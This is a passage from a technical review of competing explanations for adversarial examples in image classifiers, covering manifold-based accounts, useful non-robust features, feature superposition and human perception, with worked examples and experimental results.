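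Shamir and colleagues found adversarial examples on the data manifold in all three image collections, about four to six times as far from the original image as ordinary ones. There should be none on the manifold if the boundary were too close only in unused directions. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele had already argued in 2019 that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that those on it are generalisation errors, meaning natural-looking inputs that the network gets wrong.

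One reply is that many of these images are not adversarial. In Shamir and colleagues' examples, the attack recolours a plane and shortens its wings to make it more like a bird, or adds a loop to a 7 to make it more like a 9. If a person would change the label too, the network has not made a mistake. This reply does not apply to ImageNet, where the changes along the manifold were still too small to notice.

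These attacks may also leave the true manifold. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of it may have too many dimensions, which would let an attack use directions in which natural images don't vary. They allowed 3,584 dimensions for two ImageNet classes, while *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates roughly 20 for a single class. But the lower figure may be too low, since one of its two measures mostly counts the directions with the most variation and the other tends to underestimate when samples are limited. Without a reliable way to locate the manifold, it is hard to tell how many of these examples are on it.

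There is better evidence that errors on the manifold are a separate problem. Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 32 dimensions and trained three-layer networks with smaller and smaller starting weights in the first layer. Attacks that moved away from the data became harder, but attacks within the 32 dimensions were almost unaffected. Shrinking the starting weights therefore fixes only part of the vulnerability.

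The preference for small weights could also contribute to adversarial examples that don't depend on unused directions, because training can leave the boundary too close to the data even when the input has no such directions. The perturbation in the theorem of Frei and colleagues combines the cluster centres, so it uses directions in which the data vary widely, although the altered points fall outside the clusters.

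## The view that networks use real patterns people do not see

In the theorem of Frei and colleagues, the attacker exploits the same features that distinguish the classes. Ilyas and colleagues had argued in 2019 that something similar happens with photographs. On their account, images contain faint patterns that help predict the label, so networks learn them, and an attacker can reverse these patterns with changes too small for people to notice.

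Ordinary training only rewards a network for predicting labels. People may recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but in training these are just pixel patterns that tend to occur with the label "cat". A faint texture that predicts the label equally well is just as useful. On this view, a network that relies on the texture is doing what its designers trained it to do, and an attacker who changes the texture has changed real evidence of the label.

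### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They rescale each feature so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero,

where E stands for the average over all images. The product is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a higher average means a better predictor. A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

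E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test, but its average under attack is negative, so it then tends to indicate the wrong class.

For example, suppose a classifier has to tell cats (labeled 1) from dogs (labeled −1) using two measurements that vary independently within each class. One describes the shape of the ears and the other a faint texture in the fur. An attacker can change the pair of measurements by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.05.

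| | Ear shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cats and for dogs | 1 and −1 | 0.03 and −0.03 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy if used alone | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Usefulness | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.85 | −0.63 |

The texture is the better predictor, but it is non-robust. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula for linear features like these, in which usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times the feature's sensitivity. The texture has an ordinary usefulness of 0.95 and, after rescaling, a sensitivity of 31.6. With ε = 0.05, its usefulness under attack is 0.95 − 0.05 × 31.6 = −0.63.

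The most accurate classifier for clean data weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance, which gives the ears a weight of 4 and the texture a weight of 300. It labels 99.98% of animals correctly on clean data but only 29% under attack. A classifier that uses the ears alone labels 97.7% correctly on clean data and 97.1% under attack.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of problem for any number of measurements that follow bell curves. They traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The limit on the attacker's changes is the same in every direction, but the best classifier measures a change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. A change of 0.05 is a tenth of a standard deviation for the ears but five standard deviations for the texture. They also proved that, for a given total variance, the vulnerability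 is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction.

They also worked out what adversarial training does in this setting. For small budgets, the classifier still learns the true class averages, but it replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. In effect, it treats the texture as much noisier than it is. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weights in the example drop from 4 and 300 to about 3.7 and 2.7. Accuracy is then 98.0% on clean animals and 97.3% under attack, so the classifier has given up nearly all the accuracy it gained from the texture.

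The definition of a non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. The tilted classifier discussed earlier, with the score x₁ + 50x₂, is an example. An attacker can easily reverse the score, but all its information about the class comes from x₁. The definition therefore fits both the view of Ilyas's group and Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, and only experiments can distinguish them.

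Goh also looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10's pictures of frogs and trucks. He examined individual directions along which the pictures vary and found that the less robust directions were also less useful. No single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust, but he could build a feature that was both, either by mixing features as described above or by adding up many weak, non-robust ones. The second method resembles Goodfellow's argument about many small changes, except that here each small contribution carries a little real information.

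### Training on images without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training should produce a robust network once those features no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They could not identify the features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They treated the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which the network computes the logits, as the robust features.

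For each training image, such as a frog, they picked another at random, such as a truck. They changed the truck's pixels in 1,000 small steps until the network's list of numbers was close to the list for the frog, and labelled the result "frog". Because they had picked the truck at random, whatever remained of it could not help predict "frog". They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built a second set of images in the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter.

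| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Euclidean budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

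Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. In a reply to commentators (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019, *Discussion and Author Responses*), the same group concluded from this that no part of standard training, such as the network's design or the way it adjusts its weights, makes a network vulnerable regardless of the data it is trained on. They did not claim that the data are the only cause.

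The filtered images are not a substitute for adversarial training. They were made using an adversarially trained network, and the new network is still much less robust than that one, partly because the filtered images differ from real ones. At the smaller budget, the new network's robust accuracy was 77.3% on its own training images, 62.5% on new filtered images and 48.3% on ordinary test images. Crawford and colleagues later found that such "robust" datasets still contain non-robust features.

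### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the group's best-known experiment, a network learned from perturbed images that all seemed to have the wrong label. If the perturbations had only exploited flaws in the first network, the second network should have learned nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a simple case. If the first network gives a large weight to a direction unrelated to the class of a real image, an attacker can change the label it gives any image by moving the image slightly in that direction. A second network trained on the results would learn to rely on the same direction, which would not help it classify clean photographs.

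The second networks did much better than that. They scored 63.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images with random target labels and 43.7% with a fixed shift of each class to the next one on the list. On a newer test set, collected separately to check results on CIFAR-10, they scored 55% and 44%. The group also used nine broad categories of animals from ImageNet, with a Euclidean budget of 3 instead of 0.5, and reached 87.9% and 64.4%. The ImageNet scores look a little better than they are, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in those categories. A program that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, although nothing in the relabelled training images favours that answer.

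Of the two ways of relabelling, random labels give weaker evidence, because a new network could still learn from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose an attacker can change it by only 0.1. Half the cats keep the label "cat" and move to 1.1, while the other half are relabelled "dog" and move to 0.9. The dogs labelled "cat" move to −0.9 and those labelled "dog" to −1.1. The feature now averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A new network could use this slight difference to learn the robust feature, and would then do well on clean images without using non-robust ones.

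A fixed shift of the labels closes the loophole. Every cat is now labeled "dog" and has a value of 0.9, and every dog is labeled "cat" and has a value of −0.9, so a network that learned from this feature would get every clean image wrong.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features could contribute to these results by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With the randomly relabelled images, it reached 23.5% on the clean CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features can account for at least part of the original result. With the fixed shift, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The original 43.7% result with the fixed shift is therefore stronger evidence than the original result with random relabelling, even though its accuracy was lower.

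In the fixed-shift experiment, a network that learned the visible patterns would label a clean image as the next class on the list, while one that learned the invisible patterns would label it correctly. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of images and the shifted label to 65.5%. One would expect this result if these perturbations contained few useful non-robust features.

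The fixed shift also counts against the simplest form of boundary tilting. If the attack had reversed only a useless direction, like x₂ in the score x₁ + 50x₂, the useful part, x₁, would have kept its old value while being paired with a wrong label, and the new network would have failed on clean images. The result doesn't rule out the dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues, who explain the result by the position of a curved boundary.

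Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered another interpretation. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the 50,000 training images. He kept the 18,768 images it got wrong, with their wrong labels and no perturbations. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels had passed on information about the first network, a process known as distillation, and that this does not require perturbations.

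Wallace's experiment makes learning from wrong labels less mysterious, but distillation still requires the first network's errors to reflect something useful. Engstrom and colleagues replied that a half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and that this association helps it recognise real frogs. The useful pattern in Wallace's experiment may be a green background that anyone can see, but in the fixed-shift case it has to be in a perturbation that people can hardly notice, which distillation alone does not explain.

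If the patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately should learn many of the same ones, which would explain why perturbations transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-shift images made for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. The explanation does not cover every adversarial example, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

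### Medical images

The original experiments used photographs of everyday objects and animals. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random relabelling on five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They perturbed each image by up to 4/255 per pixel towards a random class, trained a new network on the perturbed images, and tested it on unaltered ones. Because the classes differed in size, they averaged the accuracy over classes.

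The new networks did better than chance on all five collections. They reached 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Mouton and colleagues attribute these scores to non-robust features alone, but some of the accuracy may come from the robust feature leakage that Goh found. They used only random labels, and shifting the labels by a fixed amount would be a better test.

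They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds on clean images and on images with artificial defects such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Images | Ordinary network, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Ordinary network, with defects | Adversarially trained, with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
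| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The adversarially trained networks did worse on clean images in every collection but better on defective ones in all except the X-rays. This fits the idea that non-robust features help only when new images closely resemble the training images. If a hospital changed its scanner, a network that relied on these features might lose more accuracy than they had added. However, the defects were artificial. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training ordinary networks on similar defects might narrow the gap.

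### Misleading patterns in unaltered photographs

A pattern that usually predicts the right label will sometimes point to the wrong one, even without an attacker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases by giving ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs to an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Both networks were right on 33,071 photographs and both were wrong on 9,787. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 2,140 (4.3%). Zhang and colleagues call this last group the jammed set, because they believe that non-robust features outweigh the visible evidence. With other network designs and training budgets, the group made up about 3% to 5% of the photographs.

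They then removed fine detail from the photographs with a filter. The ordinary network now labelled 31.8% of the jammed photographs correctly, but its accuracy on the photographs both networks had got right fell from 100% to 85.1%. With a stronger filter, its accuracy on the photographs only it had got right fell to 23.7%. So fine detail had helped the network with many photographs and may have misled it on others.

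To test whether the detail was misleading on its own, the group transplanted it from jammed photographs onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. These photographs then got the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, hardly more than the 0.1% expected from a random choice among 1,000 classes. When the group put a jammed photograph's own parts back together, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. They concluded that the detail misleads the network only when combined with the right coarse shapes.

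Trimming 2% from the photographs' edges and enlarging what was left removed 738 photographs from the jammed set but added 873 others. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that small changes move the problem from some photographs to others without reducing it.

Much of this could also happen if the jammed photographs were borderline cases. The ordinary network got all of them wrong by definition, so any change to its answers can only improve its score on them. A small crop should also change some answers on borderline photographs from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 52%, compared with 66% in its right answers on the photographs that only it had classified correctly. Any two networks will disagree on some images, and comparing two ordinary networks would show how much disagreement is normal.

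Which photographs are jammed also depends on the network design. For most pairs of designs, fewer than 15% of the photographs jammed for either were jammed for both. If the misleading patterns were general properties of the data that all networks learn, one would expect more overlap. The study gives good evidence that ordinary networks depend heavily on fine detail, but weaker evidence that shared non-robust features cause these particular errors.

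### How networks store the patterns and why people ignore them

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) points out that the 2019 theory describes which patterns a network uses but not how the network represents them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) addresses this gap by proposing that networks pack more features into a layer than the layer can keep separate.

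The theory also leaves open why people don't use these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that our eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that our minds may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image. Limited eyesight is probably part of the answer. When researchers filtered ImageNet photographs until only the finest detail remained, people saw plain grey, but networks trained on these images still labelled half of the test images correctly. People could see the detail once the researchers increased the contrast. But people can see a pattern without knowing what it predicts, and nobody has shown whether they could learn to classify images by the patterns in adversarial perturbations.

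Ilyas and colleagues argue that the preference for ears over texture comes from people, not from the data, so a network will have it only if its designers build it into the training. They similarly conclude that a method for explaining a network's decisions may hide the texture the network used if the method highlights only what makes sense to people, such as the ears.

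## The view that features packed together interfere

A network that relied only on robust patterns could still be easy to fool if it stored them in a way that mixed them up. This idea comes from interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their answers. In that field, a "feature" is any property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve, a floppy ear or the colour red, whether or not an attacker can easily reverse it.

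### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, one for each of its units. A layer with 512 units therefore represents the image as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. If an image contains features with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the layer's output is roughly

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

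where v₁ is the direction of the first feature, with length 1. A later layer can read the strength of a feature by taking the dot product of h with its direction. The reading is exact if all the directions are at right angles, but a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such directions.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so that some directions overlap. The dot product vᵢ·vⱼ measures the overlap. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The reading for feature j is then

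vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i

The second part is interference. For example, if the directions for "wheel" and "snout" overlap by 0.1, a picture with a wheel of strength 1 and no snout still produces a snout reading of 0.1.

Interference usually does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. This fails only when both features are present, which happens in 1 in 10,000 images if each appears independently in 1% of them. A space with more dimensions can also hold a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so most overlaps can be small.

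Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their small networks compressed a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then tried to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always present, the network kept only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each direction in the pentagon has a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and a negative bias b can cancel small positive interference.

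### How overlap helps an attacker

These safeguards work because ordinary inputs contain few features at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that every change pushes the same reading in the same direction.

Suppose a target feature overlaps 500 others by 0.1 each. Its reading then depends on 501 feature values, with a weight of 1 for its own and 0.1 for each of the others. For a fixed Euclidean budget, the largest possible change in the reading is the budget multiplied by the length of this list of weights:

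√(1 + 500 × 0.01) = √6 ≈ 2.4

The feature is therefore about 2.4 times as sensitive as one with no overlap. With a budget of 0.1, the best attack raises the target feature by 0.041 and each of the others by 0.0041. The reading rises by 0.245, five-sixths of which comes from the 500 unrelated features. If the budget limited each feature's change separately, as the max norm does, the target would be 51 times as sensitive as a feature with no overlap.

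The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow's argument about many small changes, but superposition gives a reason for the many small weights, which are a side effect of storing more features than there are dimensions. Some interference is then unavoidable. When N directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the squared sensitivity averages at least N/m, which is about 6 for 501 features in 84 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues add that more data may not help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited training data.

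The researchers tested the idea on their toy models with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks often failed because most of the ReLUs were switched off and gave no gradient, so they calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training with perturbations of 80% of the input's length. The researchers were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

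The toy models take features as their inputs, but someone attacking a photograph can change only its pixels. Superposition explains how small changes to many features can add up. The toy models leave out the earlier step, in which the attacker must find a tiny change to the pixels that alters all those features.

### Changing superposition in small networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire suggest that an attack can build up from layer to layer, as false readings in one layer feed into the next and cause more false readings there through interference.

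Their main experiments used toy models with 100 features in 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity, since sparser features lead to more superposition. They then attacked each with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise to avoid the problem of switched-off ReLUs. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. With the attack from the 2022 study, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

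Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because sparser inputs switch on fewer ReLUs and so give the attacker fewer ways to attack. They also changed robustness directly, by training models on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had twice as much interference on average as the robust one.

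The robust models were often harder to fool than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. Some of the gain in robustness may also be specific to the attack. The researchers trained and tested these models with one-step attacks, and image networks can learn to resist such attacks while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones. They measured the fall in superposition from the weights, so that result does not depend on how they tested robustness.

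### Looking for superposition in ResNet18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the outputs of one layer of the first. It converts each output into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the output by adding up one learned direction for each non-zero number. A common training objective is to minimise

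‖h − h′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where h is the layer's output, h′ is the reconstruction and z₁, z₂ and so on are the entries in the list. The second term keeps most entries at zero. Another version simply keeps the k largest entries. If the method works, each entry corresponds to one feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an image network. Other researchers had trained these versions on ImageNet, either without adversarial training or with it at a Euclidean budget of 1, 3 or 5. Each autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 non-zero entries. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier to describe with a few entries.

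Adversarial images also activated more entries than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features at once, but an unfamiliar input might also activate more entries because the autoencoder has not learned to describe it.

The reconstruction result has a similar weakness, because adversarial training might make a layer's outputs vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not any features overlapped. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also reports better reconstruction for a robust model, but the error was only 2.65% lower. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not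 test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a more mixed result. They calculated each entry's share of the total activity, p, and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

Four equally active entries count as 4 features. If one entry accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of units gives the group's measure of superposition.

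If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this measure. It did in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but with only two classes the measure as much as doubled. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some.

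These results contradict the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. They are weaker evidence against the claim that interference causes adversarial examples, because F measures how evenly activity is spread over the entries, not how much their directions overlap. The count also depends on how the autoencoder is trained, and the group recommends using it only for comparisons.

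### Attacks on the last layer

Stevinson and colleagues avoided using autoencoders by studying a network's last layer. Each class's weights in that layer give the direction that counts as evidence for the class. A standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 1,000 class directions in a 512-dimensional space, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another.

The researchers began with an artificial task in which each input contains several amounts of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network has to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. This task lets them recalculate the correct label after an attack, so they don't have to ask people or assume that the label is unchanged.

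Suppose the network's first layer computes h = Ex, and an attacker wants class t to overtake class s. If w_t and w_s are the two class directions, a perturbation δ changes the difference between their logits by (w_t − w_s)·Eδ. For a Euclidean budget ε, the most effective perturbation is

δ = ε · Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) ÷ ‖Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖

In the trained networks, the evidence for each class c entered the hidden layer in roughly the direction of w_c, the last layer's weight vector for that class. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s), where s is the original class and t is the target, even if c is neither.

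Two three-class examples from the paper show why this matters. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1) in both. Class 3 points along (1, 1) in the first example and (1, −1) in the second, scaled to length 1. An attacker wants the network to switch from class 1 to class 2. In the first example, the attack leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged, and the difference between the logits for classes 1 and 2 changes by the same amount as the true difference in evidence, 1.41ε. In the second, the attack mostly lowers the evidence for class 3. The difference between the logits changes by 2ε, but the true difference in evidence changes by only ε, so the network can switch to class 2 while class 1 is still correct.

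When Stevinson and colleagues attacked their trained networks with PGD, the perturbations closely matched the formula's predictions. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. But the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so the match does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the formula in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

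The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are better evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions settled at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell:

| Hidden layer | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
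|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone cannot explain the fall. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, but eight classes in two dimensions gave only 11.1%.

The same theory predicts when an attack will transfer. Rotating all the directions in a network together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same overlaps have the same best attack even if their weights look different. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on data with different correlations between classes and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. When the classes were independent, each network arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% did. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours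 in a fixed circular order, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. On this account, attacks transfer because regularities in the data lead separate networks to similar overlaps.

The group then trained vision transformers, another common type of image network, on four collections of photographs. They inserted a bottleneck, a narrow layer whose width they could vary, just before the last layer. For each successful attack, they compared the change in each logit with the change predicted from the overlaps. They left out the original and target classes, whose logits have to move in any successful attack. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from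 the overlaps.

The two-dimensional bottleneck may explain much of the high correlation. All ten logits depend on just two numbers, so almost any change that turns "truck" into "car" will move the other eight logits in a similar pattern. The correlation shows that overlap affects how the attack changes the other logits, but not that the attack needs the overlap to succeed.

Bottlenecks can also arise without being built in. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore make networks more vulnerable, but this experiment measured the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeeded.

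### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi tried to use non-robust features, the useful patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, to explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. He used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features robust and 70 non-robust. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity he tested. At the two highest levels, a model with ordinary training kept all 100 features.

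The result depends heavily on how Elimadi made the features non-robust. He multiplied the robust features by 6 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. At the highest sparsity, a robust feature has a value of about 5.7 when it is present, and a non-robust one about 0.19. The attacker can change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length, or about 0.9. This is about a sixth of a robust feature's value but nearly five times a non-robust feature's.

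The toy model's error is the squared difference between the original and restored values. Restoring a non-robust feature perfectly reduces this error by at most about 0.04 when the feature is present, while restoring a robust one can reduce it by more than 30. But if the model passes the non-robust feature through at full strength, an attacker who uses the whole budget on it can add about 0.9 to the error, so the obvious solution is to drop the non-robust features.

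The small values are only part of the explanation, because ordinary training kept the same features at high sparsity. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove features that an attacker can easily overwhelm. It is much weaker evidence about whether adversarial training does the same in image networks, because the features of real images don't divide into two groups 30-fold apart in strength. Elimadi acknowledges that the results can be sensitive to this ratio, and varying it would show how large the gap has to be for features to be removed.

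Elimadi's first experiment also does not fit his explanation well. All 100 features had the same range of values and the same sparsity, so none was designed to be less robust than the others. Adversarial training still made the model drop more features than ordinary training did. It may therefore lead the model to drop features simply because this limits interference, even when all the features are equally robust. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because the effect appeared consistently there. At much higher sparsity, the model kept every feature under both kinds of training.

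### Primary cause or one cause among several

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is "at least one causal factor", and they take seriously the possibility that it is the main one, because it could explain all the major facts about adversarial examples. Perturbations would look like noise because they combine many unrelated features, and adversarial training would reduce accuracy because the network must drop some of its packed features.

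Superposition is also compatible with the experiment in which networks learned from mislabelled adversarial images. In the example with 500 overlapping features, the attacker changes the target feature ten times as much as any other. The perturbation therefore contains some real evidence for the target class, which a new network could learn. But other theories explain many of the same facts, so superposition's fit with them is only modest evidence that it is the primary cause.

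Simple models are a serious problem for the stronger claim. A linear classifier has no hidden layer in which to pack features, yet Szegedy's group found one about as easy to fool as a network with two hidden layers. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They expect it to matter most in networks with too few dimensions for their features, because an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

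Their own vision transformers offer a partial test of how much it matters in practice. Widening the bottleneck greatly reduced the overlap between class directions on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under attack, at a max-norm budget of 2/255, hardly changed:

| Bottleneck dimensions, for ten classes | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with blur, noise and similar defects | Accuracy under attack |
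|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on defective images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack did not. But the figures are also evidence against the idea that overlap in the last layer is the main weakness of these networks. Cutting that overlap by four-fifths raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. The network with the most overlap kept 20% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 15% for the network with the least.

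Superposition in earlier layers could still cause adversarial examples, since the bottleneck changed only the end of the network. To test this, researchers would have to reduce superposition throughout a network and then measure its robustness. Bereska and colleagues propose doing this with units designed to discourage superposition.

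## The view that models and people group images differently

Researchers often attribute adversarial examples to a mismatch between machine and human perception. In one sense this is true by definition, because every adversarial example is an image that a network and a person classify differently, whatever the cause.

The weak version of the claim only restates the definition of an adversarial example. It would be just as true if tilted boundaries or interfering features caused the vulnerability, and it gives no reason to expect one network to be more fragile than another. A middle version is that the norms used to limit an attacker's perturbations are a poor measure of what people notice. Only the strong version is an alternative to the explanations discussed so far. It holds that networks divide the space of images into classes differently from people, that researchers can measure the difference,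 and that this difference causes the vulnerability.

### Norms and what people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested the middle version on people in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to alter it more strongly, step by step, until they could just see a difference. They could go back to the original at any point. The researchers used ten kinds of change, including two gradient attacks, and analysed the answers of the 42 participants who passed every attention check.

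If a norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size under that norm. They did not, as these medians on the 0-to-255 brightness scale show:

| Photograph | Changes compared | Measure | Size when people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | PGD attack; every value moved toward the middle of the scale | Euclidean norm | 1,049; 4,402 |
| Cat | Small central rectangle; larger central rectangle | Max norm | 35; 12 |
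| Cat | 288 red values scattered at random; 288 red values around the eyes | Change per value | 62; 37 |
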